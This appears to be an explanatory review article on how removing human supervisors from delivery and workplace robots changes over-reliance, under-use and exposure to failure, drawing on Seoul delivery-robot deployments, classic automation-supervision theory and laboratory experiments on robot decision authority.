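# Removing the human supervisor from robot teams: how full autonomy changes over-reliance, under-use and exposure to failure

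## Supervised robots, robot teammates, and the meaning of misuse and disuse

Human-robot teaming is the practice of giving people and robots parts of the same task, and the research field that studies it. For most of the field's history, one of the people has been a supervisor, whose job is to watch the robot and correct or stop it. As robots have grown more reliable, companies have started to remove the supervisor or assign one supervisor to many robots. Everyone else near the robot then has to decide how much to rely on it, and often nobody is responsible for catching its mistakes.

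Delivery robots in Seoul have gone through much of this change in about five years. *New Industry Regulations Stuck in 'Analog'* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, January 2022) described a convenience store where four employees of the robot company Newbility worked shifts from 10 a.m. to 11 p.m. because the rules required a person to follow a delivery robot whenever it went outdoors. That July the industry ministry announced that it would drop the requirement. According to Lee's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations*, a company that could fully control its robots remotely could instead name a remote manager as the person responsible, and one manager could handle several robots. An amended law then allowed outdoor robots on pavements, according to The Korea Times' *Robots slowly integrating into everyday life in Korea* (2023).

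Woowa Brothers, which runs the food delivery platform Baemin, began a commercial robot service in the Gangnam district in February 2025 with four robots. A remote operator could oversee two or three. By December 2026 it had more than 20 robots, and one operator could oversee them all. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports that the robots now cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The company credits a change in its monitoring system. Operators used to watch every robot continuously, and now they receive a task only when a robot needs help.

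A person steps in for the remaining 0.8%, or roughly 56 of the about 7,000 kilometres driven each month. The 99.2% figure is based on interventions, so a mistake that nobody noticed would not lower it.

### Supervisory control and the ten levels of automation

In the older arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine acts alone for short periods and under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and occasionally drives it directly or gives it new instructions. The idea developed in work on undersea vehicles, when human divers were reaching their limits and fully autonomous robots did not yet exist. An operator might program a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, watch it work, and take over with the control stick if the arm slipped.

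Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out a ten-level scale for dividing work between a person and a computer. In the form that later writers usually give, it runs as follows:

1. The person decides and does everything.
2. The computer lays out all the options.
3. The computer cuts the options down to a few.
4. The computer recommends one option.
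5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts and tells the person only on request.
9. The computer acts and tells the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without involving the person at all.

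The scale fits one person, one computer and one decision, but teamwork rarely involves only these. A delivery robot might steer along the pavement at level 10, wait for a remote operator's approval at a difficult crossing (level 5), and depend on shop staff to load the food (level 1). Researchers call such a machine semi-autonomous, but no single level on the scale describes it. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

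The scale helps describe the robot but does little to describe the people around it. Two robots can both operate at level 7 even if an attendant walks a few steps behind one and the other sends its reports to an office across the city. The scale doesn't record this difference, which matters a great deal if the robots roll towards a child.

### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

The standard vocabulary for what goes wrong between people and automation comes from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*. They define four terms:

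- *Use* is the voluntary switching on or off of automation by its operator.
- *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can lead people to monitor badly or to make biased decisions. The word does not imply malice.
- *Disuse* is neglect or under-use of automation.
- *Abuse* is a decision by designers and managers to automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance.

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. Some paper mill operators showed disuse when they rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

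False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who ignore how rare the real event is. Suppose a robot checks for a dangerous obstacle every metre, a real one appears once in 1,000 checks, and the detector catches 99% of real obstacles but raises a false alarm on 1% of clear checks. In 100,000 checks it will flag about 99 real obstacles and raise 999 false alarms. About ten in eleven alarms will be false, even though the detector is right in 99% of checks. A remote operator therefore has a reason to start ignoring the alarms, but one who does will eventually ignore a real obstacle.

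Unlike misuse and disuse, abuse is committed by managers, before any operator uses the machine. Parasuraman and Riley warn that it tends to leave operators with whatever tasks the automation could not do, and that it can promote both misuse and disuse. Removing a supervisor is also a managerial decision, but it counts as abuse only if the people who make it disregard the consequences for everyone still working with the robot. The same decision could therefore be abuse at one company and not at another.

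These definitions were developed for operators, such as pilots and plant controllers, who can switch the automation on and off. A nurse or shop assistant who shares a corridor with a robot often has no such control and has not been told to monitor it. For them, misuse can mean not checking what the robot brought, and disuse can mean fetching the item themselves while the robot stands idle. The terms still apply, but a researcher who records only who turned the robot on or off will miss most of the misuse and disuse.

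### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

Lee and See partly accept that misuse comes from too much trust and disuse from too little, but they distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that follows, such as delegating a task, following advice or leaving a result unchecked. In the framework they adopt from social psychology, beliefs about a machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automated system and still do the job by hand because switching the system on would take too long.

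People may also rely on a robot they don't trust. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) points out that a soldier might always send a robot to attempt bomb disposal because the task is so dangerous, however confident the soldier felt about doing it by hand. An observer who saw only the reliance would infer a good deal of trust, and might be wrong. Because trust and reliance can differ, a questionnaire score for trust is also weak evidence of what people will do when a robot rolls towards them.

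Trust is *calibrated* when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See call it overtrust when trust exceeds the machine's capability and distrust when trust falls short. Overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust may lead to disuse. Lee and See also define *resolution*, which is how closely trust follows differences in capability, and *specificity*, which is whether trust attaches to particular functions. If a robot completes 99% of its trips on dry pavement and 70% in snow, a co-worker's trust has poor resolution if it is almost the same in both conditions, even if it is about right on average. With specific trust, a person can rely on the robot's navigation and still doubt its grip.

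Lee and See also draw on organisational research to argue that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical. The same applies to robots. While an attendant walks behind the robot, a shopkeeper's opinion of it matters little, because the attendant will deal with most errors. Without the attendant, whether anyone checks the robot depends on the shopkeeper's opinion of it.

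### Three changes that need not come together

When a company removes the supervisor, there may be nobody watching the robot, nobody able to stop it, or nobody on site accountable for it. Any one of these can happen without the others.

Operators of Baemin's service can still intervene, but they have largely stopped watching the robots continuously. An operator who is not watching can step in only after something attracts their attention, usually a signal from the robot, and a robot whose software has misread the scene may not send one. It is also common for people to see a problem but be unable to intervene, as when a passer-by sees that a robot is about to block a wheelchair user but has no way to stop it. Watching alone does not guarantee much either, since people who only monitor a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing.

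South Korea's 2022 rule change concerned presence and responsibility. It allowed the responsible person to move from the pavement to a remote control room and still take over from there. San Francisco Public Works is stricter. Its testing permit requires a human operator to stay within 30 feet of the delivery robot for the whole test, which keeps all three functions in one person. The European Union's Machinery Regulation treats supervision as crucial for robots in autonomous mode, according to *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, a legal analysis.

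Hidden human help can make robots look more autonomous than they are. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent more than 120 hours in two Seoul districts with established robot deliveries. Employees in casual clothes and face masks followed the seemingly unaccompanied robots with smartphones and controllers, and hid in nearby buildings while customers collected their food. Cheon and Shin call this "staged autonomy". Residents who watched these deliveries would find it hard to calibrate their trust in robots working alone, because the robots they saw had help.

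Full autonomy, in the strict sense, means that the robot chooses and carries out its actions with no person assigned to approve or correct them. Few commercial robots on public streets meet that standard. Baemin's operators are closer to remote assistants, who answer requests for help but do not watch all the time. Job titles do not make the distinction clear. *Attune* (2026), a paper about robot operators' attention, describes work that ranges from driving a robot directly to monitoring one that hardly ever needs intervention.

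### Who is left

Besides remote assistants, co-workers usually remain, and they tend to take on extra tasks. Restaurant staff in Cheon and Shin's study had to carry orders outside, load the robots, watch a separate app and split large orders between machines. A café owner contrasted this with delivery riders, who walked in and took the food. None of the staff had the title of supervisor, but timely, properly loaded deliveries depended on them.

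Bystanders, whom researchers call incidentally co-present persons, also remain. *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, a study of online videos, describes them as people who encounter the robot without intending to interact with it. They never chose to use the robot, so the terms misuse and disuse fit them awkwardly, but they do affect its safety record. Cheon and Shin's (2026) methods paper, *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, reports that pedestrians consistently gave way while the robots rarely moved first to avoid anyone. When pedestrians give way, they may prevent collisions that no log will record as near misses.

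The manager who deploys the robot also remains involved, though seldom on the pavement. The manager decides how many robots each assistant covers, what co-workers learn about the robot's limits, and whether anyone investigates small failures.

### From tool to teammate

Researchers often describe the larger shift as a move from tool to teammate. Ososky and colleagues, writing when soldiers mostly drove military robots by remote control, expected more autonomous robots to take an active part in shared work and soldiers to go from operators to collaborators. A teammate in this sense has its own part in the task and no standing duty to watch the others.

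The comparison with human teams is limited. Members of a good team have mental models of the equipment, the task, how the team interacts, and what each colleague knows and can do. Ososky and colleagues observe that a robot is both equipment and colleague, so a person needs to know its mechanical limits as well as its role. People also easily read intentions into machines, and the paper describes a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to "rescue" a robot. Its main recommendation is therefore that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than maximum trust. A robot with known, predictable faults may make a better partner than a more reliable one whose failures nobody can anticipate.

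A robot teammate can still have a human supervisor. Ososky and colleagues expected soldiers to leave the control station and join in the work while keeping a looser supervisory role. Many robots also work unsupervised without collaborating with anyone. Studies that compare "tools" with "teammates" may therefore vary the robot's social role, its authority or the human oversight, and readers have to check which.

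### What there is to find out, and how

The main practical worry is failure exposure, the expected harm from robot failures that nobody catches in time. As a rough formula:

failure exposure = number of failures × share that nobody catches in time × average harm of an uncaught failure

Suppose an attendant catches nine in ten of a robot's failures. If the attendant leaves and nobody else catches any, exposure to failure rises tenfold, and the robot would have to fail a tenth as often to keep exposure unchanged. If co-workers and passers-by catch half, it would have to fail a fifth as often. The effect of removing a supervisor therefore depends on both the robot's reliability and what the remaining people do. Misuse reduces the share of failures they catch. Disuse may lower exposure because the robot does less, but the robot then also does less of the work it would have done well. A task is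 trust-sensitive if both too much and too little trust harm it. For example, a hospital gains nothing from a medicine robot if nurses accept every delivery unchecked or if they fetch everything themselves.

Four kinds of work help show how much removing the supervisor changes misuse, disuse and exposure to failure, and what designers of trust-sensitive tasks can do about it. Theory can predict which way each should move and why, but seldom by how much. Laboratory experiments give the best evidence about causes because they can randomly assign people to a robot with more or less authority. However, their volunteers usually meet the robot for an hour and know that nobody will let it hurt them. Field trials put trained people and working robots in realistic conditions, but they are expensive, so the number of teams is often small. Tests of design measures can show whether a warning or a display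 changes reliance in one setting, but not whether the effect would last through months of routine use.

Crash investigators can often reconstruct real harm second by second. But because they start from a failure, they cannot tell from a crash file how many similar trips ended safely, or how many did so only because somebody jumped out of the way. Researchers can catch some of those cases by observing everyday operation. Cheon and Shin argue for walking alongside commercial robots because experiments in controlled settings, often with prototypes, miss much of what happens on a crowded street. They chose sites with more than a year of operation so that the novelty had worn off. However, they had no matching street where the same robots ran without the hidden attendants, so they could not measure what those attendants prevented.

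## What theory predicts when the supervisor is removed

Most theory about supervising machines comes from chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, and much of it predates robots that could share a workplace with people. It mainly predicts that a person who only watches a reliable machine will often miss its rare failures. If so, removing the supervisor from a very reliable robot reduces protection less than it appears to. Removal still reduces protection somewhat, and it also changes what everyone else near the robot has to do.

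### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers who regard operators as unreliable try to replace them with automation, but leave them the tasks nobody knows how to automate. These are usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

Taking over needs skill, and skill fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. An expert who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the alarm sounds, and the job is then harder than the operator's old daily work because something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might come in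 15 to 30 minutes before taking control, to get a feel for the process. A remote assistant whose screen suddenly shows a robot stuck halfway across a junction has no time to prepare in this way.

Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Managers have tried to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

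The supervisor may also be unable to judge the system's decisions. Companies install automatic control because it decides faster or better than a person, so the person cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A capable controller can also hide a fault by compensating for a slow drift until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

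Several of Bainbridge's remedies were meant to maintain the supervisor's skills, such as a short period of manual control in each shift or regular simulator training. The most successful systems hardly ever need a person but may need the largest investment in training, which is a problem for a company that bought robots to save labour. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. Many pavement robots can shut down simply by stopping, which makes their supervisors easier to do without, though stopping on a level crossing isn't safe. Failures that unfold within seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge advised against building the plant.

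### Endsley's automation conundrum

In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Mica Endsley generalizes these observations into what she calls the automation conundrum. As designers make a system more autonomous and reliable, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over successfully when they have to. Operators come to trust a machine that rarely fails, so they look at it less and turn to other jobs. They also understand a task less well when they watch it than when they do it themselves.

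Machine learning may make this worse. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) lists five new problems, including that people struggle to understand AI and that its limits are hard to see. A supervisor who can't see those limits doesn't know when to pay closer attention to the robots.

The conundrum concerns the chance that a supervisor catches a given failure, not how many failures there are. Suppose a robot starts to fail a tenth as often, and its supervisor, now bored, catches 40% of failures instead of 80%. The share of failures the supervisor misses triples, but the number missed falls by 70%. The supervised robot is safer than before, although the supervisor contributes less to that safety.

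People who accept the conundrum draw different conclusions from it. Endsley wants designers to keep people engaged, with better interfaces and a shared picture of what person and machine are each doing. *To automate or not to automate* instead proposes a "cliff-edge" principle, under which either a person or a machine should control a task, because anything in between causes problems. Engineers would hold the technology back until it could take over completely. On that view, the worst robot to deploy is one good enough to make its supervisor complacent but not good enough to work without one. The principle gives little help with the practical difficulty of knowing when a robot can take over completely.

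### The pooled evidence and its critics

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested the trade-off by pooling 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given function, or if it also took on later functions in the sequence from gathering information to acting. Few of the papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, recorded ties where differences were not statistically significant, and calculated Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to +1.

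More automation was associated with better routine performance (16 studies, average tau +0.51) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (nine studies, −0.34). Wickens and colleagues call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Situation awareness also tended to fall as automation increased (11 studies, −0.29). Experiments with robots have examined this loss too.

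Performance after a breakdown worsened most sharply where the automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions, as every autonomous robot does. In the six studies that crossed this boundary, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose actions themselves keep an awareness of the situation that helps them when the automation fails. The study-by-study figures imply that only two of the six studies measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the Berlin group that led the meta-analysis, so the −0.90 is not decisive. Tau also describes only the direction and consistency of a trend, so it can't show how many more failures a supervisor will miss.

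Researchers disagree about whether trained professionals show the same pattern. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 studies tested anyone other than students. Those four gave no consistent result even for routine work. Airline pilots did better with more automation, military personnel routing simulated drones did worse, and the other two groups showed no effect.

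In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) studied licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-scope control-room simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose with automation, and they found no effect of automation on how the crews handled failures.

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the study had tested the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the simulated plant stuck, but the automation, which guided crews through test procedures, kept working and would be expected to help them deal with the fault. Wickens and colleagues added that the study did not measure routine performance, that it may have had too few crews to detect a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the predicted trade-off. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their sceptical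 conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020).

The objection about the valve carries some weight for robots, since a supervisor is most needed when the robot is wrong. Wickens and colleagues accept that nobody has settled how far the effect extends to real workplaces. All 18 pooled experiments kept an operator at the controls, so they bear on how useful a supervisor is as automation increases but did not test any team without one.

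### When a supervisor reduces harm

Supervisors can do harm themselves by stepping in when nothing is wrong, for example by halting a robot that was about to clear a junction. A fair comparison has to count this harm along with the failures that nobody catches. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* sets out an expected-value method for such choices. It weighs missed failures and false alarms by their costs and by how often failures occur. A cut-down version for robot supervision needs four quantities:

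- *q* is the share of tasks in which the robot fails.
- *d* is the share of those failures that the supervisor catches in time.
- *f* is the share of trouble-free tasks in which the supervisor intervenes needlessly.
- *h* is the share of needless interventions that do harm.

Assume for now that every uncaught failure does harm, that all harms are equally bad, and that nobody except the supervisor catches anything. The chance of harm per task is then *q* without a supervisor and *q*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *q*)*fh* with one. The supervisor helps when:

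*q* × *d* > (1 − *q*) × *f* × *h*

The left side is the harm the supervisor prevents, and the right side is the harm the supervisor causes. All the numbers below are invented to show how the balance between the two changes. *h* is 10% throughout, and *f* is 1% in every case except the last.

| Invented case, per 1,000 tasks | Missed failures | Harmful interventions | Total harm with supervisor | Total harm without |
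|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot (*q* = 2%), alert supervisor (*d* = 80%) | 4.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| Reliable robot (*q* = 0.2%), alert supervisor (*d* = 80%) | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Reliable robot (*q* = 0.2%), inattentive supervisor (*d* = 40%) | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| The same, but the supervisor seldom intervenes (*f* = 0.5%) | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |

The unreliable robot fails 20 times in 1,000 tasks. Its alert supervisor catches 16 of these failures and misses four. The supervisor also intervenes needlessly about ten times in the other 980 tasks, and one of those interventions does harm. Removing this supervisor would quadruple the harm, from five incidents to 20.

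With the reliable robot, whether the supervisor helps depends on attention. An alert supervisor still helps, and would stop helping only if the robot failed less often than about once in 800 tasks. For an inattentive supervisor, the threshold is about once in 400 tasks. Better reliability therefore doesn't make the supervisor harmful in this example unless attention also drops, as Bainbridge and Endsley expect it to. Even then, a bored supervisor may make fewer needless interventions, and halving them is enough to make the supervisor useful again.

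A company would struggle to tell which case it was in. By conventional statistical standards, it would need more than 800,000 tasks under each arrangement to have a good chance of detecting the difference between 2.2 and 2.0 harmful outcomes.

Harms also differ in severity, so each side of the inequality should be multiplied by the average severity of its harms. The inattentive supervisor of the reliable robot prevents 0.8 failures per 1,000 tasks and causes 1.0 harmful interventions. This supervisor therefore reduces total harm if a missed failure is on average more than 1.25 times as bad as a harmful intervention, as it would be if missed failures injured pedestrians and harmful interventions only delayed meals. If a missed failure is ten times as bad, 1,000 tasks produce 13 units of harm with the supervisor and 20 without. A manager who counted only incidents could remove this supervisor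 and see the count fall even though the service had become more dangerous.

Co-workers may also catch failures while doing their own jobs. Let *t* be the share they catch. The supervisor then helps only with failures that co-workers would have missed, so the left side of the inequality shrinks to *q* × (1 − *t*) × *d*. If co-workers catch half of the unreliable robot's failures, removing its alert supervisor raises harmful outcomes from about three to ten per 1,000 tasks, rather than from five to 20. For the reliable robot with the inattentive supervisor, removal lowers them from 1.6 to 1.0. This arithmetic assumes that the two people's misses are independent, which is optimistic because some failures are hard for anyone to notice. For example, if a hospital robot brings the wrong medicine in the right-looking box, everyone is likely to miss it.

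Co-workers may also look less carefully when they think somebody else is looking. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) lists this diffusion of responsibility among the reasons people use machines badly, along with mental shortcuts and misplaced trust in the machine. Suppose the unreliable robot's co-workers catch 20% of failures while they believe a supervisor is watching and 50% once they know nobody is. After the company removes the supervisor, 1,000 tasks produce 10 harmful outcomes if it tells the co-workers and 16 if it doesn't. The danger is greatest where supervision fades without an announcement, as when remote operators stop watching continuously but shop staff still assume someone is watching the camera feed.

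### How misuse and disuse change form

Whether people rely too much or too little on a machine may depend on when they learn its answer. Dzindolet and colleagues report an experiment in which students viewed about 200 photographs of terrain for three-quarters of a second each and judged whether a soldier was hiding there. A computer gave its verdict before they answered. The students erred in 27% of the cases where the computer was wrong, which the researchers counted as misuse, and in 13% of the cases where it was right, which they counted as disuse. Misuse exceeded disuse whether the computer was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time.

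In related experiments, the students answered before they saw the computer's answer. Afterwards they could stake a small reward on either their own answers or the computer's. Among those who had learned the computer was far more accurate, 81% still chose their own.

By analogy with the students judging photographs, a robot that arrives with the job already done gives its co-workers an answer before they have formed their own, which should encourage them to skip checks. Staff who must decide whether to send the robot or go themselves already have their own way of doing the job in mind, and may under-use the robot. The same nurse could do both in one shift. The analogy is loose because the students had no patients waiting and no colleagues to ask.

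Managers misuse robots when they deploy them where they don't work well, for instance by sending them out in snow because they did well on dry pavements. This is also abuse if managers ignore the effect on the staff who have to rescue the robots. An attendant might have turned a robot round at the first icy kerb, but with no attendant, a bad deployment can continue until somebody complains.

Designers as well as operators can over-rely on automation, and the results can be deadly. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, cites the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic flight-control software depended on a single sensor. Its designers believed the software could not fail. They left it out of the user manual, and pilots were not trained to override it.

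Removing the supervisor also changes disuse. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual during the night shift unless management was present. A co-worker with no such switch may instead give the robot only unimportant loads or redo its work. Redoing the work can be worse than having no robot. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance lowered performance because operators still made the decisions and also had to check the computer.

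Managers will find this kind of disuse harder to see. Switching to manual can leave a record, while a robot that people avoid just looks as if there is little demand for it. Workarounds may also continue after the problem that prompted them is gone. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments in which people ran a simulated juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days, and could set each subsystem to manual or automatic control. Within a session they rarely changed a setting, even after a failure. If hospital staff behave similarly, fixing the robot's fault won't by itself get them to use it again.

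### Whether to call the robot a teammate

Whether co-workers treat a robot as a colleague may affect how closely they watch it and how readily they accept what it does. Researchers have argued about this for years, partly because "teammate" can mean a social partner or just a machine whose work is interdependent with other people's.

Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, defend the social reading. They contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone that flies as a fighter pilot's wingman. The autopilot does a fixed job that the pilot can easily verify, so the pilot treats it as part of the controls. The wingman has to respond to situations that nobody specified beforehand, so the pilot needs to know its goal and whether it will help in trouble. Lyons and colleagues argue that people evolved social habits for this sort of dependence, and that a machine can draw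 on them if it communicates, signals its intent and works from a shared understanding of the task. They cite an experiment in which people complied twice as often with a drone's route planner when they could see the reason for a proposed course change, though the added compliance is an improvement only if the planner was right.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues rely less on psychology in their argument. In their approach, called coactive design, designers work out where people and robots depend on each other, then make sure that each can observe, predict and redirect the other as needed. More autonomy changes this interdependence but doesn't end it. A delivery robot that navigates perfectly still needs somebody to load it, and that person needs to know when it is about to leave.

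Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass challenged the idea of robots as teammates in 2007. They argued that people may find robots untrustworthy and reject them from teams because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a later Shneiderman book, quotes their conclusion that "robots fail as teammates."

Shneiderman agrees, and wants designers to aim for both high automation and high human control. He thinks that thinking of machines as teammates encourages designers to copy people instead of using what computers do better, such as advanced sensing, and blurs who is responsible. Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan says in SF Magazine's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers* that people who treat humanlike robots as peers may misuse them out of attachment or expect them to take responsibility.

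An experiment in *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996) complicates both positions. The researchers told some of their 56 participants that they and a computer were interdependent. These participants rated the computer's information more highly and conformed to it more. Giving people a shared team identity with the computer had no such effect. Greater conformity could plausibly lead to misuse, which supports the critics. But the effect came from interdependence, and people who share a task with a robot are interdependent with it whatever their employer calls it, so dropping the word "teammate" might not change their behaviour much.

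The objection from Groom and Nass is strongest against robots that are meant to fill a human role. It has less force against Johnson and Bradshaw, whose robots need to be observable and predictable but don't need a sense of self. Shneiderman's alternative is difficult to apply here because it requires high human control, and the company wants to remove the person who would exercise it. He accepts full computer control where a person has no time to act, as with airbags and pacemakers, provided that designers test the devices extensively and monitor them in use. However, a robot on a crowded pavement operates in much less standardised conditions than an airbag.

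Shneiderman's point about responsibility holds up better. A co-worker may well assume that whoever has the task will answer for the result, but a robot can't do that. Shneiderman also cites roboticist Robin Murphy's law that any robot deployment will fall short of its target level of autonomy and leave too few ways to coordinate with the people who have to deal with the problems. A company that takes this law seriously would decide who those people are, and tell them, before it removes the supervisor.

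## Experiments that give the robot more authority

In theory, people lose track of a task as they hand more of it to a machine. Experimenters can test this by varying how many decisions a robot makes while keeping the task the same. Most of them keep a person in charge, so their results are better evidence about giving a supervised robot more authority than about removing the supervisor.

### Letting the robot divide the work

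*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams* (Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in a small mock factory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Each team had a participant, a researcher playing an assistant, and a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. The team had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. For each kit, one team member went to an inspection station, checked the parts and brought them back, and then one of the people built that piece of the model. The robot could only fetch kits, not build. It needed two minutes per kit, longer than most people took, so the researchers told participants it was doing an extra audit.

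Only one worker at a time could use a station, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. These rules made it hard to divide the 16 jobs well. Twenty-four people from around the campus each tried three ways of doing so, in balanced orders:

- Under manual control, the participant assigned every job.
- Under semi-autonomous control, the participant chose their own jobs and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
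- Under autonomous control, the robot assigned every job.

In all three, the robot's scheduling software ordered the jobs and set everyone's start times, so even participants with manual control left much of the planning to the robot.

| Who divided the work | Planning (mean seconds) | Assembly (mean seconds) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 | 897 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 | 672 |
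| Robot | 30 | 520 | 550 |

Robot control saved 347 seconds compared with manual control, 285 of them in planning (called "rescheduling" in the paper). The planning figure probably overstates what a factory would gain, because participants divided the whole team's work only once, with pen and paper, and a factory that makes the same product every day could reuse a good plan. The 62 seconds saved in assembly, about 11%, is a better guide. Practice had about as large an effect, cutting mean assembly time from 585 seconds in participants' first trial to 519 in their third, but the order of the arrangements was balanced so that practice did not favour any one of them.

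Gombolay and colleagues found that participants were most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the jobs, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. The researchers had expected participants to like shared control best and robot control least. One participant wrote that planning for three workers was "a headache". A few disagreed, including one who said there was something "soul-sucking" about taking the thinking away from workers.

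Participants may have liked robot control because the team worked better or because it spared them a tedious chore, and the experiment can't separate the two. The researchers did not tell participants their times, so participants had to judge the team's speed by feel. A later experiment by the same group suggests that people aren't very good at this. The robot varied how much work it gave 18 participants and whether they liked the tasks, in schedules of about equal length. They felt most strongly that the team had been as fast as possible when the robot kept them busy with tasks they liked.

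Gombolay and colleagues repeated the experiment with a human co-leader in place of the robot to find out whether the robot itself mattered. Like the robot, this person could only fetch. They worked at the robot's pace and pretended to plan on paper while the same software produced the schedule. Participants rated the human co-leader higher than the robot on trust, respect and understanding, but who did the planning affected their opinion of the robot much more than their opinion of the human. They were still glad to hand the robot the schedule although they trusted it less than a person, which is another case where reliance did not match trust.

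The participants who chose their own jobs also showed something like disuse. Those with a robot co-leader took on about 12% more work than the software would have given them, while those with a human co-leader took on about 11% less. Gombolay and colleagues suggest that people underestimate the time they need for a task and overestimate the time others need, and that they may do this more with a robot. The result is tentative and needs another experiment, because they noticed the tendency only after looking at the data and individuals varied widely.

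### Knowing less about the team

The 2015 paper recommended giving robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team. Some of the same researchers later qualified that advice in *Computational design of mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors* (Gombolay, Bair and colleagues, 2017). They used almost the same Lego task to measure what people knew about their team. Each of the 20 students worked under only one of the three arrangements. Once the jobs had been divided, every participant had three minutes to study the schedule. About 200 seconds into the work, the experimenter stopped the task and gave them an unexpected questionnaire.

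Endsley devised this method for pilots in flight simulators, where the experimenter blanks the displays and asks what was on them. The Lego builders had to say what each team member was doing, had just finished, had finished so far and would do later. They also had to say who would do the remaining jobs if the robot became unavailable. The researchers scored the answers by counting errors:

errors = sum over the three workers of (jobs wrongly named + jobs left out)

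A perfect score was zero. If the assistant was building kit A and the participant answered kit D, that counted as two errors, one for naming a wrong job and one for leaving out the right one.

| Who divided the work | Mean errors about current jobs | Mean errors about all past jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant and robot | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

Under robot control, participants' errors about current jobs were, on average, roughly equivalent to putting one of the three workers on the wrong job. They did significantly worse than under shared control, but not significantly worse than under manual control. For past jobs, they did significantly worse than under manual control, but not significantly worse than under shared control. The paper reports no significant differences for the job each worker had just finished or for future jobs. It gives no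 scores for the question about losing the robot, which comes closest to what a person would need to know to take over.

There were fewer than seven people per arrangement on average, so the ranking of shared and manual control means little. Manual and robot control also differed in how long participants spent on the plan. Those who divided the work themselves spent several minutes making the plan, then had the same three minutes to study it as everyone else. They may have remembered more because of this extra time rather than because they had authority over the plan. An experimenter could check this by asking people under robot control to spend the same extra minutes rehearsing the robot's plan. If their errors fell to the manual level, a company could let the robot plan and still keep its staff informed, though it would save less time.

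Participants under robot control also felt less sure about what their teammates were doing than those under manual control. This is mildly reassuring, because people who know they have lost track can ask. But participants who shared the planning also felt less sure than those who did all of it, even though they made no more errors about current jobs. Confidence seems to have matched participants' share of the planning more closely than their knowledge.

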